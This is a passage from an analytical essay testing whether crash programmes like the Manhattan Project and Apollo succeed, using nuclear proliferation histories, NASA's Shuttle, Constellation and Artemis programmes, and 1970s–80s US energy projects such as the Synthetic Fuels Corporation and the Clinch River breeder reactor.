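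If ten successes fell at random among Hymans's 17 projects, all seven early projects would succeed only 0.6% of the time. If ten fell at random among Jo and Gartzke's 21, at least seven of the twelve early programmes would succeed about 24% of the time. The drop in the success rate is therefore striking on Hymans's list but could easily be chance on Jo and Gartzke's. Hymans says that other lists show the same basic trends, which is right about the direction of the drop but not its size.

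The increase in the time needed is better supported, since it appears with either set of start dates. But the later average comes from only three countries. By Hymans's dates, South Africa took five years and North Korea 29. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold with different dates. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* warns that, with so few successes, small changes in coding can reverse a result.

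### Why Hymans blames politicians

Hymans thinks bomb projects go well when managers give scientists ample resources, let them control their own work and appeal to their national pride. Politicians ruin this by deciding technical questions themselves and by using greed and fear to motivate people. Staff then avoid drawing attention to themselves and blame one another.

Following the sociologist Max Weber, he calls states with strong, rule-bound civil services "legal-rational". Leaders there may want to meddle, but their institutions discourage it. In "neopatrimonial" states, where a strongman rules through personal loyalty, little stops him from meddling, and he will meddle more if he badly wants the bomb. Most of the early projects were in legal-rational states, and most of the later ones were in neopatrimonial states.

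*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) considers several other explanations for the slowdown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. Some people blame half-hearted leaders, but Hymans thinks leaders usually lose interest because the project is already going badly. Poverty does not explain the failures either. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, also by Hymans, finds that the states that failed had considerably higher income per person, on average, when they started than the states that succeeded.

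### Iraq and Libya

In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Saddam Hussein responded by releasing Iraq's top nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and putting him in charge of a weapons project. Hymans thinks the project progressed well until Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over. In 1987 Kamel asked a team leader how long it would take to get a crucial machine running. The team leader thought it would take two years, but he was afraid to say so and promised one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the machine broke on its first test run.

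Kamel also made scientists repeat work that others had finished, and his sudden changes of technical direction made much of the earlier work useless. Two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he launched a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). The effort stalled before the war ended. After spending about $1 billion over a decade, Iraq had no weapons-grade material.

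*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) contains three reviews of Hymans's book and his reply. One reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, points out that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames Jafar's own authoritarian management, Iraq's weak industry and its shortage of skilled staff. He also asks why the same regime managed to build ballistic missiles and chemical weapons. Hymans replies that Kamel made political control far worse, but this doesn't explain the slow progress before Kamel arrived.

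Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed scientists for her book *Unclear Physics* (2016), describes almost the opposite problem in Iraq and Libya. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she writes that scientists ran both programmes without interference from the ruler most of the time. Neither ruler understood nuclear science, and the scientists told them only part of what was happening. The Arms Control Association's *Books of Note* (2016) summarises her argument that both men had weakened state institutions to secure their own power, and so had no good way to check on progress.

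These accounts can be reconciled. A ruler who cannot tell whether his scientists are making progress may leave them alone for years, then lose patience and send in someone like Kamel. Juan Perón of Argentina also struggled to judge experts. In 1951 he announced that the physicist Ronald Richter had achieved controlled fusion, a claim that drew ridicule abroad. Hymans calls Richter part con man and part madman. Richter's case suggests that scientists need someone competent to check their work as well as the freedom to do it.

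Braut-Hegghammer and Hymans also disagree about how close Iraq came to a bomb. She thinks it was dangerously close to a major breakthrough when the 1991 ceasefire interrupted the programme, according to CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*. Hymans thinks the programme had already crumbled from within. He points out that Saddam started the war without waiting for a bomb, then kept nuclear staff inside their facilities as human shields. This is good evidence that Saddam had stopped valuing the project, but Saddam may have been wrong about its prospects, especially if his scientists were telling him so little.

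There is less dispute about Libya. It bought everything on offer from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to several governments. When Muammar Gaddafi gave up the project in 2003, after 33 years by Hymans's dates, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its crates. Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s, and Braut-Hegghammer thinks this made Libya's problems worse than Iraq's at every stage.

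### Germany and Yugoslavia

Jo and Gartzke write that Germany had a full-scale weapons programme from 1941, but Wellerstein notes that by the end of 1944 the Americans had found it to be insubstantial. The German army had decided against a large programme in 1942, and Germany never attempted industrial-scale production. It is therefore better described as having declined to launch a crash programme than as having failed at one.

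Germany's decision not to pursue a crash programme looks sensible in hindsight. Even the Americans, with far greater resources, did not test a bomb until two months after Germany surrendered. A German crash programme would probably have used up scarce labour and materials and produced nothing in time.

Yugoslavia decided more than once to build a bomb. Jo and Gartzke date its first programme to around 1950 and say Tito halted it in the early 1960s. After India's nuclear test in 1974 he ordered his leading scientists to build one, but too many capable people had left. Hymans blames civilian nuclear cooperation, which had given Yugoslav scientists contacts and opportunities in the West. A dedicated effort in the 1980s ended in 1987. Kampani objects that this is a story about emigration, so it offers little support for Hymans's theory about meddling rulers. The objection seems right, although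 Hymans does say that a badly managed project gains less from foreign links and may even suffer from them.

### The successes and their borrowed knowledge

The Soviet Union and China are hard to reconcile with Hymans's argument. Stalin and Mao were not known for respecting professional autonomy, yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, far earlier than American officials had expected, and China followed in 1964 (Axios, *How the world's nuclear stockpiles have shifted since Hiroshima*, 2020).

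Hymans answers that Soviet physicists kept a good deal of independence within the police state. In China, General Nie Rongzhen protected the scientists from political interference and chose people for their expertise. He liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." The bomb project took nine years and finished three years ahead of its target date. Hymans thinks a merely competent manager would have finished too late, because Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 and top nuclear scientists ended up working on pig farms. China's nuclear submarine project, still unfinished at the time, suffered badly.

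Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, accepts that respect for scientists helps but doubts that it comes from a country's institutions. He points out that the United States scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses, but finished its bomb fastest. Hymans replies in the roundtable that institutions create tendencies which exceptional people can overcome, and that the index is very crude. He prefers to judge each country from many kinds of historical evidence, though he admits that other researchers would find this hard to replicate. This approach risks circularity, because a historian who already knows that China succeeded and Iraq failed may be tempted to see Nie's firmness as leadership and Kamel's as bullying. A fairer test would have people rate the management of each project without knowing how it ended.

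The successful states also drew heavily on other countries' work. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and China had Soviet help at the start. Pakistan, which began in 1972 and had a weapon by about 1987, used designs Khan had taken from his work in the Netherlands. Even the Americans had considerable early help from Britain and Canada. Every state that finished after 1945 also knew that a bomb was possible.

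Foreign technology wasn't enough by itself. Libya, for example, left imported nuclear equipment in its packing crates. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that even training scientists or supplying research reactors made recipients more likely to seek the bomb and eventually to get it. Hymans thinks the benefit depends on how well the recipient manages its project. Both could be right, since help may raise the average chance of success while doing little for a badly managed project like Libya's.

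### Programmes that somebody stopped

Many of the failed programmes ended before anyone could know whether their engineers would have succeeded. Among the eleven states on Jo and Gartzke's list that did not get a bomb, Germany and Japan were defeated in the Second World War. Sweden shut its programme down in 1969. Taiwan stopped under foreign pressure in 1976, and South Korea's programme ended in 1975 after the United States guaranteed its protection. Romania's ended when its regime fell, and Argentina and Brazil gave up theirs together in 1990.

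Leaving out these eight programmes raises the success rate from 10 of 21 to 10 of 13, or 77%. That is probably too high, because governments more readily trade away projects that are going badly, and some of the eight might have failed anyway. The chance that a determined state would build a bomb if nobody stopped it was perhaps between a half and three-quarters.

Outside threats may also explain some of the slowdown. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that how a state pursues the bomb affects its chance of success. The Arms Control Association's *Seeking the Bomb*, a review of his later book, explains that the United States and the Soviet Union could "sprint" because nobody was able to stop them. Most states that might try now are vulnerable to attack or sanctions, so they have to hide their work or find a powerful protector. Hiding presumably takes time, even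 when inspectors are as lax as Hymans says they were before the 1990s.

Attacks don't always work as intended. Hymans thinks Israel's 1981 raid turned Saddam's vague interest into a dedicated project. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The History of Nuclear Proliferation* records that the United States and Israel have more recently bombed Iran's nuclear sites. If Iran never builds a bomb, it will be hard to separate the effect of the bombing from that of the mismanagement Hymans described in 2012.

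### How unusual the American project was

About half of the states that tried to build a nuclear weapon succeeded, and the Manhattan Project was the fastest of the ten successes. It took three years, less than half the average even for the early successes. This record fits the earlier evidence that the project had a reasonable chance of building a bomb but little chance of finishing before the war ended. A government that wants to copy the project for its speed would therefore be copying an exceptional case.

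The Manhattan Project was also the only project to succeed before anyone had shown that a bomb would work. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, five states started nuclear weapons programmes before the first test in July 1945. Britain joined the American effort, Germany and Japan were defeated, and the Soviet Union finished four years later with the help of stolen information. Only one project can be first, so this doesn't mean the others were badly run. But the success rate of about half comes mostly from states repeating what had already been done, so it probably overstates the chances of a state attempting something new.

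Iraq's programme under Kamel had several of the features that people admire in the Manhattan Project, including secrecy, urgent deadlines, duplicated work and a powerful director with the ruler's backing. Leslie Groves had the authority to make competing plants work together, and Kamel also had plenty of authority. But Groves had senior scientists who could tell him that a design would not work, as Oppenheimer's laboratory did with a plutonium design in 1944, while the Iraqi team leader who thought he needed two years was afraid to say so.

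## NASA after Apollo

Comparing the American and Iraqi bomb projects can only suggest why one worked and the other didn't, because the two countries differed in so many ways. Apollo is easier to compare with NASA's later programmes, because the country and the agency stayed the same, as did many of the engineers and contractors. If Apollo succeeded because the United States had learned how to run such projects, NASA should have been able to run another one successfully.

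### What NASA promised for the Shuttle

President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in January 1972. NASA presented it as a reusable spacecraft that would make flights to orbit cheap and routine. According to the policy researcher Roger Pielke (Michigan Public, 2011), the agency was then talking about 48 flights a year, at a marginal cost of about $15 million each.

These forecasts came out of a budget dispute. NASA's first design, in which both the booster and the orbiter would fly back for reuse, would have cost about $12 billion to develop. In May 1971, as Heppenheimer (1999) recounts in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, the White House budget office proposed capping NASA's total budget at $3.2 billion a year. NASA's managers offered to keep Shuttle spending below $1 billion a year, about half of what their design needed at its peak. They switched to a craft with a disposable fuel tank and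 boosters recovered from the sea, which was cheaper to develop but more expensive to fly.

NASA also had to show that the Shuttle would pay for itself. Launches made up only about a tenth of the cost of a typical satellite programme, so cheaper launches alone couldn't justify the investment. Economists at Mathematica, a consultancy working for NASA, also counted savings on the satellites, for example from bringing them back for repair. They took their list of future missions from the Aerospace Corporation, which had based it on data from the manufacturer Lockheed. One version of the list had 514 flights between 1979 and 1990. In 1973 GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed a version with 581 flights, about 12 years of flights at 48 a year.

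Most of the Shuttle's running costs were fixed, so the cost per flight depended heavily on how often it flew. Suppose NASA pays $3 billion a year for staff and facilities however often the Shuttle flies, plus $100 million for each flight. Each flight then costs about $160 million at 48 flights a year, but $850 million at four. A high forecast of demand therefore produced a low price, which in turn made the forecast look plausible. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of a Shuttle in 2003, concluded that NASA could never have kept many of the promises it made to win approval.

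### How the Shuttle turned out

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011, or about four and a half times a year, which was about 91% fewer flights than forecast. The average benefit shortfall for bus rapid transit, the worst project type in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, was 58%. Yet developing the Shuttle cost only about 15% more than estimated, after inflation, and it first flew about three years late. Judged by its development overrun alone, the Shuttle would look like a better project than the average railway.

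Pielke put the programme's full cost at about $200 billion in 2010 dollars, or $1.5 billion per flight. His earlier estimate, reported in *Total Tally of Shuttle Fleet Costs Exceed Initial Estimates*, was $173 billion for an expected 134 flights, or about $1.3 billion each. The hundredfold gap between $1.5 billion and the promised $15 million exaggerates the overrun, because the $15 million was a marginal cost. If it was in the prices of the time, it would also be nearly $80 million in 2010 dollars. NASA's own figure late in the programme was about $450 million per mission. On that comparison, the Shuttle cost roughly six times what NASA had promised.

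Fourteen astronauts died on the Shuttle, seven aboard Challenger in 1986 and seven aboard Columbia in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the first accident, found that managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The actual rate was 1 in 68. The Columbia board traced the second accident partly to the compromises NASA had made to get the Shuttle approved and to the years of tight budgets and schedule pressure that followed, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

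The Shuttle did work, however. Astronauts used it to launch the Hubble Space Telescope and repair it in orbit, and to assemble most of the International Space Station. NASA met a difficult technical goal by flying the first reusable crewed spacecraft to orbit. But the Shuttle did not provide cheap and frequent access to space, which was why Nixon had approved the programme.

### Constellation

In January 2004, a year after the Columbia accident, President George W. Bush told NASA to return people to the Moon by 2020. His father had announced a similar plan in 1989, but Congress wouldn't pay for it after NASA estimated that it would cost around $500 billion. In 2005 Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, set out the programme that became Constellation, which included two new rockets, a crew capsule called Orion and a lunar lander. Griffin called it "Apollo on steroids" and expected a landing by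 2018 at a cost of $104 billion.

In 2009 President Obama asked a committee led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, to review the plans. The committee found that the smaller rocket would probably not carry crews to the space station until 2017, after NASA planned to have brought the station down. Under the existing budget, NASA couldn't afford to develop the lander until well into the 2030s, if ever. The committee thought a worthwhile exploration programme would need about $3 billion a year more.

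Obama proposed cancelling Constellation in February 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion on it. The program had made one test flight, using a rocket with a dummy upper stage. Because Constellation was never finished, it would not appear in a database of cost overruns.

### The Space Launch System and Orion

Congress saved parts of Constellation in the NASA Authorization Act of 2010, which ordered the agency to build a crew capsule and a heavy rocket. These became Orion and the Space Launch System (SLS). Congress's goal was to have both in service by the end of 2016. NASA first launched them together in November 2022, without a crew, and four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026. Both belong to the current Moon programme, Artemis, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Artemis* (2026).

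How late that crewed flight was depends on the baseline.

| Baseline for Orion's first crewed flight | Planned date | Delay by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bush's deadline of 2004 | 2014 | more than 11 years |
| Congress's goal of 2010 | end of 2016 | more than 9 years |
| NASA's formal baseline | April 2023 | 3 years |

GAO's *NASA* (2026) measures cost overruns against the formal baseline, which NASA sets only after finishing a preliminary design. Even by that measure, developing Orion cost about $3.5 billion more than the planned $6.8 billion, an overrun of roughly 50%.

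NASA and its inspector general, an internal watchdog, also give very different totals. CBS News reported that NASA put the cost of developing SLS for its first flight at about $11 billion and Orion's at $9.3 billion. The inspector general counted every related project and put the total at $93 billion for 2012 to 2025. In January 2024 Scott, the acting inspector general, told Congress that each of the first four launches would cost at least $4.2 billion. That figure excludes another $42 billion, mostly for development, according to the Columbia Gorge News. Spreading the $42 billion over four flights would bring each to about $14.7 billion. The average would fall if NASA flew more often, as it would have for the Shuttle.

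### Artemis in late 2026

NASA once planned to land astronauts on the Moon in 2024, then moved the date to 2025, 2026 and mid-2027, according to IFLScience. In February 2026 NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, changed Artemis III from the planned landing mission to a test in Earth orbit. The crew will practise docking with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. NASA now aims to make the first landing on Artemis IV in early 2028. In October officials said Artemis III was on track for mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). Officials will choose between the landers once tests show which is better, CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports.

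Isaacman's plan is probably more sensible than the old one, since Apollo astronauts also practised docking in Earth orbit before the first landing. But a 2028 landing still looks optimistic. A Blue Origin rocket exploded in May 2026, and as of that month SpaceX hadn't demonstrated the transfer of fuel between spacecraft in orbit that its plan requires.

Isaacman also stopped work on four systems he no longer needed for the first landings. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) shows how their contracts had grown.

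| System | Original contract | Value when work stopped | Projected cost if finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful upper stage for SLS | $962 million | almost $2 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Second launch tower | $383 million | almost $1.6 billion | $2 billion |
| Adapter for the new upper stage | $131 million | $353 million | $497 million |
| HALO, a module for a station orbiting the Moon | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | no estimate |

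NASA may reuse some of the hardware. NASA's cost record is about to look better. Orion accounts for 73% of the accumulated overruns in GAO's annual survey of major projects under development, and it leaves the survey next year because it has flown. The SLS upgrade also drops out, because NASA has abandoned it. GAO warns readers to separate such changes from real improvement, but anyone comparing only the headline totals could easily mistake them for better cost control.

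Funding for the landing is uncertain. For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $8.5 billion for Artemis, an increase of $731 million, but proposed cutting NASA's total budget by 23% to $18.8 billion. Both a Senate subcommittee and the House Appropriations Committee rejected the overall cut; the subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion and the House committee $24.4 billion, according to Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026). Neither bill had become law by early December, and NASA was running on stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December. On 23 November the White House asked Congress to add $2 billion for Artemis to the next stopgap, according to Smith's *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (2026).

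GAO asked NASA in December 2019 to estimate the full cost of the first landing. As of May 2026 NASA still hadn't, so nobody will be able to calculate an overrun for it.

### Where the extra money and time went

Tight annual budgets raised total costs. In 2018 NASA put the new upper stage aside to concentrate on the main rocket, and Boeing kept its upper-stage workforce longer than planned. The Shuttle's designers had made a similar trade-off, saving on development but making every later flight more expensive.

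Changing goals did at least as much damage. Bush set the Moon as the goal, Obama changed it to an asteroid and then Mars, and Trump changed it back to the Moon. NASA ordered the second launch tower while the upper stage that required it was still in early design. By 2025, NASA's own changes had added $203 million to the adapter contract, and the contractor's overruns had added $62 million. This pattern fits the evolutionists' account in the dispute over transport costs. But some of NASA's dates were hardly honest mistakes. The agency set a launch date of November 2024 for HALO even though several analyses put its chance of being ready by then below 1%.

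Members of Congress also had local reasons to keep particular projects going. In the 2010 act they told NASA to use existing contracts, workers and Shuttle parts where practicable, which protected jobs in states such as Alabama, Florida, Texas and Utah. Reusing old parts was supposed to save money, but the contracts for SLS engines and boosters, both derived from the Shuttle's, ran $6 billion over budget and six years late, according to Payload's *NASA Inspector General Highly Critical of SLS Spending*. In 2025 Congress provided another $6.7 billion for SLS, Orion and the lunar station, and NASA paused the station the following March. Still, a programme that takes 15 years needs supporters in Congress, who tend to want something in return. The spread of jobs probably helped SLS survive several changes of president, while Constellation was cancelled after the first one it faced.

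The contracts gave companies little reason to economise. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee. Bechtel underestimated how hard the launch tower would be to build, and NASA had to pay the extra cost. The inspector general also questioned nearly $6 million in performance fees that NASA had awarded Bechtel despite its poor work. Cost-plus contracts also make the selection problem worse, because a company that wins with a low estimate doesn't bear the loss when the work costs more.

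NASA also used cost-plus contracts for Apollo, so the contracts can't be the whole explanation. They suit work that nobody can price in advance, but the customer has to watch costs closely and be able to decide quickly. Webb's NASA had plenty of money and one fixed goal, which made this easier.

### Buying flights at a fixed price

Under a fixed-price contract, the company receives an agreed sum and covers any overrun. In 2006 NASA began trying a similar arrangement for cargo flights to the space station, paying companies set amounts as they reached milestones and expecting them to invest their own money too. SpaceX delivered its first cargo in 2012 and Orbital Sciences in 2013. Using a cost model, NASA estimated that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket by the agency's traditional methods would have cost about $4 billion. SpaceX said it had spent about $390 million on the Falcon 9 and a smaller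 predecessor together. Even if NASA's estimate was three times too high, SpaceX spent less than a third of what the traditional methods would have cost.

The cargo program also had failures. Rocketplane Kistler, one of the first two companies NASA chose for cargo, couldn't raise enough private money, and NASA dropped it in 2007 after paying it $32 million. Orbital lost a cargo ship in 2014 and SpaceX lost one in 2015.

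In 2014 NASA signed fixed-price contracts for crew flights, worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX, and hoped to fly by 2017. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner didn't carry any until June 2024, when thrusters failed and helium leaked on the way to the station. NASA sent the capsule home empty, and its two astronauts returned with SpaceX nine months after leaving Earth. Boeing has lost around $2 billion on Starliner, most of which taxpayers would have paid under a cost-plus contract. But NASA had earlier agreed to pay Boeing $287 million on top of the fixed price, partly to keep it in the programme.

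Starliner's failure did limited harm because NASA had a second supplier, just as the Manhattan Project had more than one way of making bomb fuel. With a single supplier, a fixed price gives the government less protection, since the company can threaten to stop work. In 2021 NASA agreed on a fixed price with Northrop Grumman, the only supplier of the HALO module, but it found it hard to manage a development project that way and switched to a cost-plus contract in 2024.

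The Moon landers are the hardest test of fixed-price contracting so far. By March 2026 SpaceX's contract had grown by 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1%, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA's Moon Lander Programs*. The SLS contracts grew far more. A fixed price limits what the government pays, but it can't make immature technology ready on time, and both companies are behind schedule. NASA's latest changes to the missions could also raise the price.

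NASA's experience suggests that fixed-price contracts work best when engineers already understand the technology, the customer knows what it wants, and the company can sell to other customers. Rockets and cargo capsules met those conditions fairly well. A crash programme usually meets few of them, because it starts before the design is settled and the state is often the only customer.

### Whether NASA ever had Apollo's money again

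Defenders of the Apollo model can reply, with good evidence, that none of these later programmes was a fair test, because no president gave them Apollo's priority. In 1970 Nixon said that space activities should no longer be separate leaps "accomplished on a crash timetable", as Heppenheimer records. The inspector general's figure of $93 billion for Artemis covers 14 years, as does the $309 billion figure for Apollo, so Artemis received about a third as much, or slightly more after adjusting for inflation. None of NASA's later human spaceflight programmes meets the definition of a crash programme, so their troubles are weak evidence of how often crash programmes fail.

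More money wouldn't have solved everything. The Shuttle's full cost comes to nearly $300 billion in 2025 dollars, almost as much as Apollo's, though NASA spent it over 40 years. Congress often gave SLS more than the White House had requested, and the rocket still came years late. Most of NASA's major projects that finished development since 2009 avoided large overruns, but three out of 53 accounted for almost half of the total overrun, according to GAO's *NASA* (2025). GAO adds that NASA struggles most with its most expensive and highest-priority projects. GAO means priority within the agency, which isn't the same as a president's backing, but that priority evidently doesn't ensure that a project runs well.

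If the defence is right, it also makes Apollo a less useful precedent, because a new programme's chance of success then depends on whether the government funds it like Apollo and keeps doing so. American presidents have announced plans to land people on the Moon four times, in 1961, 1989, 2004 and 2017, and only the first plan got Apollo's priority. Suppose a programme has an 80% chance of success with that priority and a 20% chance without it. If one in four new programmes gets it, a newly announced programme has a 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35% chance of success. Both success rates are guesses, and four announcements are a very small sample, but quoting only the 80% assumes that the programme will get Apollo's priority and keep it, which NASA has found the hardest part.

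Artemis now has a rival and a deadline, two of the things people admire in Apollo. The rival is China, and the White House wants a landing in 2028, before the Chinese arrive and before Trump leaves office. Payload quotes Isaacman as saying that the new plan "is how NASA changed the world". But NASA lost about 22% of its civil servants in 2025, whereas its staff more than tripled in the first six years of the 1960s. A president can name a rival and a deadline much more easily than he can get Congress to fund a program on Apollo's scale every year until the landing.

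## The energy crash programmes of the 1970s and 1980s

NASA never again had Apollo's money, but Stine calculates that federal energy research received an average of $7 billion a year from 1975 to 1980, in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo. The energy money was spread across many technologies, and even at its peak its share of the economy was only a quarter of Apollo's. Still, the politicians behind it deliberately copied Apollo, with large sums, public deadlines and frequent references to the Moon landing. Their programmes are therefore the nearest thing to a direct test of the analogy.

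### Project Independence

In the autumn of 1973, after war broke out in the Middle East, most of the region's oil producers cut their output. In *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)*, President Nixon (1973) asked Americans to turn down their heating and promised that the country would be able to meet its own energy needs by 1980. He set this goal "in the spirit of Apollo, with the determination of the Manhattan Project", called it Project Independence, and said he had ordered far more funding for it than the Manhattan Project received.

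The United States imported a net 6.0 million barrels of oil a day in 1973, according to the Department of Energy. Net imports rose to 8.6 million in 1977 and were still 6.4 million in 1980. They made up about 35% of the oil Americans used in 1973 and 37% in 1980. Nixon had also spoken of developing the "potential" for self-sufficiency, a vaguer goal than ending imports, but the country didn't have that either. Lower consumption accounted for more than 60% of the fall in imports after 1977, according to figures in the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2010*. Domestic production rose only slightly.

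### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Synthetic fuels, or synfuels, are made from coal, shale or tar sands as substitutes for ordinary oil and gas. Grossman (2009), in *U.S. Energy Policy and the Presumption of Market Failure*, traces federal interest in them to the Second World War. The government gave up making oil from coal in 1952 because it cost far more than ordinary oil. President Ford proposed 20 large synfuel plants in 1975, but the House rejected the funding by one vote.

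Oil prices jumped again in 1979. Government analysts forecast that oil would reach $120 a barrel by the mid-1990s, which would have made synfuels very profitable. In June 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support private plants, mainly by guaranteeing prices and loans. The law set targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. It authorised $20 billion at first and another $68 billion if Congress agreed, as the consultant Harry Perry explains in Resources' *Whither Synfuels*.

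*The Death of Synfuels*, by the economist Hans Landsberg in *Resources*, shows how unrealistic the targets were. Nobody had ever built a plant producing 50,000 barrels a day, which would have cost around $4 billion and used 7 million tons of coal a year. The 1987 target required ten such plants within seven years, and the 1992 target another thirty.

By early 1983 companies were building only two major synthetic fuel plants, and both had received federal help before the Synthetic Fuels Corporation existed. Together they were designed to produce the equivalent of 32,000 barrels of oil a day, according to Resources' *Synfuels* (1983). The following year *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development* reported that the corporation itself had signed contracts for two projects. Their expected output was 9,500 barrels a day, or 1.9% of the 1987 target.

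Oil prices began to fall in 1982, and companies abandoned one project after another. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a bill that closed the corporation the following April. Grossman estimates that it wasted $1 billion to $3 billion, less than 4% of the $88 billion Congress had envisaged. The corporation fell far short of its production targets, but it lost fairly little money, partly because a price guarantee costs the government nothing until a plant produces fuel.

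The loan guarantees were riskier. Five companies built the Great Plains coal-to-gas plant in North Dakota with a $1.5 billion loan guaranteed by the Department of Energy. It began commercial production in 1984. The following year its owners defaulted because they expected to lose money without more federal aid, and the department had to take over the plant. In 1988 the department sold it to an electricity cooperative, which kept it running for decades. Great Plains met its technical goal, but it failed commercially for the companies that built it and was expensive for the government.

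### Why a working plant was not enough

Apollo 11's success was permanent once its crew was home. A synfuel plant, by contrast, has to make fuel more cheaply than its competitors for decades, and its engineers control only their own costs.

In the early 1980s, estimates of the cost of making liquid fuel from coal ranged from $35 to $50 a barrel. Suppose a plant produces 50,000 barrels a day at a cost of $45 a barrel. If we ignore inflation, its profit or loss depends on the oil price as follows.

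| Oil price per barrel | Profit or loss per barrel | Profit or loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| $120 (forecast for the mid-1990s) | $75 profit | $1.4 billion profit |
| $35 (peak in 1981) | $10 loss | $180 million loss |
| $15 (roughly the price in 1986) | $30 loss | $550 million loss |

The chemistry is the same in all three rows. High oil prices also tend to fall, because they encourage companies to look for more oil and customers to use less. A programme that Congress launches when oil is expensive is therefore likely to finish when oil is cheaper.

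A later project, which the Clinton White House compared to Apollo, failed for the same reason. In 1993 the government and the three big American carmakers set out to develop an affordable family car that could travel 80 miles on a gallon of petrol. They built high-mileage prototypes but could not make them cheaply enough to sell, and the programme closed in 2001 after the government had spent about $1.5 billion. By then Toyota and Honda, which the government had excluded, were selling hybrid cars that got 50 or 60 miles per gallon. Grossman treats this as a victory for markets over governments, but he also notes that hybrid engines drew on federal research from the 1970s and that the Japanese companies had some help from their own government.

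A national AGI project could have either kind of goal. An AI system built for the armed forces needs only one customer, but the broad economic benefits that Chessen and Martell want would depend on companies choosing the project's system over commercial rivals.

### The Clinch River Breeder Reactor

A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses by turning a common form of uranium into plutonium. In the 1960s American officials expected uranium to run short, and the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the country would have 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it ended up with 103. The commission planned a demonstration breeder at Clinch River in Tennessee to show electricity companies that the technology was reliable and affordable.

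*The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019) gives the first cost estimate as $400 million. The government authorised the project at $699 million, and the Environmental Law Reporter (1975) and several GAO reviews recorded further increases in the estimate.

| Date | Estimated total cost | Increase over the authorised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation, around 1972 | $699 million | |
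| 1975 | $1.77 billion | 153% |
| 1981 | $3.2 billion | 358% |
| December 1982 | $3.6 billion | 415% |
| September 1983 | $4.2 billion | 495% |

American prices more than doubled over this period, so the real cost probably rose two- or threefold. But GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982) found that the official figure left out the plutonium needed to fuel the reactor. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (1982) put the total at $8.8 billion, though the foundation was campaigning against the project.

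By 1975 the original case for the breeder reactor no longer held. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had expected, uranium was more plentiful, and the boom in ordinary reactors was over. The economist Linda Cohen told Anne Michaud in an interview that the government should have gone back to small-scale research at that point (*Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*). Instead, the government kept trying to build the plant for another eight years and cut breeder research to help pay for it.

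President Carter tried to cancel the Clinch River reactor in 1977, largely because plutonium can also be used in bombs, but the reactor had powerful supporters and Congress kept funding it. Contractors across the country worked on it, and Howard Baker of Tennessee led the Senate majority from 1981. Sokolski, who lobbied against the reactor, recalls that many House members had traded their votes for public works in their own districts and feared losing those projects if they changed sides.

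Conservative groups joined environmentalists in opposing the Clinch River Breeder Reactor. Energy officials also had to show the project's supporters in Congress a film of concrete exploding on contact with liquid sodium, the reactor's coolant. In 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 to end the project's funding. It had already spent $1.66 billion, according to GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983). The reactor never produced any electricity, so the project missed its technical goal as well as its budget.

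### Cohen and Noll's explanation

Cohen and the economist Roger Noll think that elections push governments into this kind of mistake. A small research programme employs a few scientists for years on work voters can't see, while a demonstration plant brings construction jobs and contracts to many districts and gives politicians something to point to before the next election. Politicians therefore have a reason to start building before the research is finished. Once work begins, they also have a reason not to cancel it, because the people who would lose their jobs will notice.

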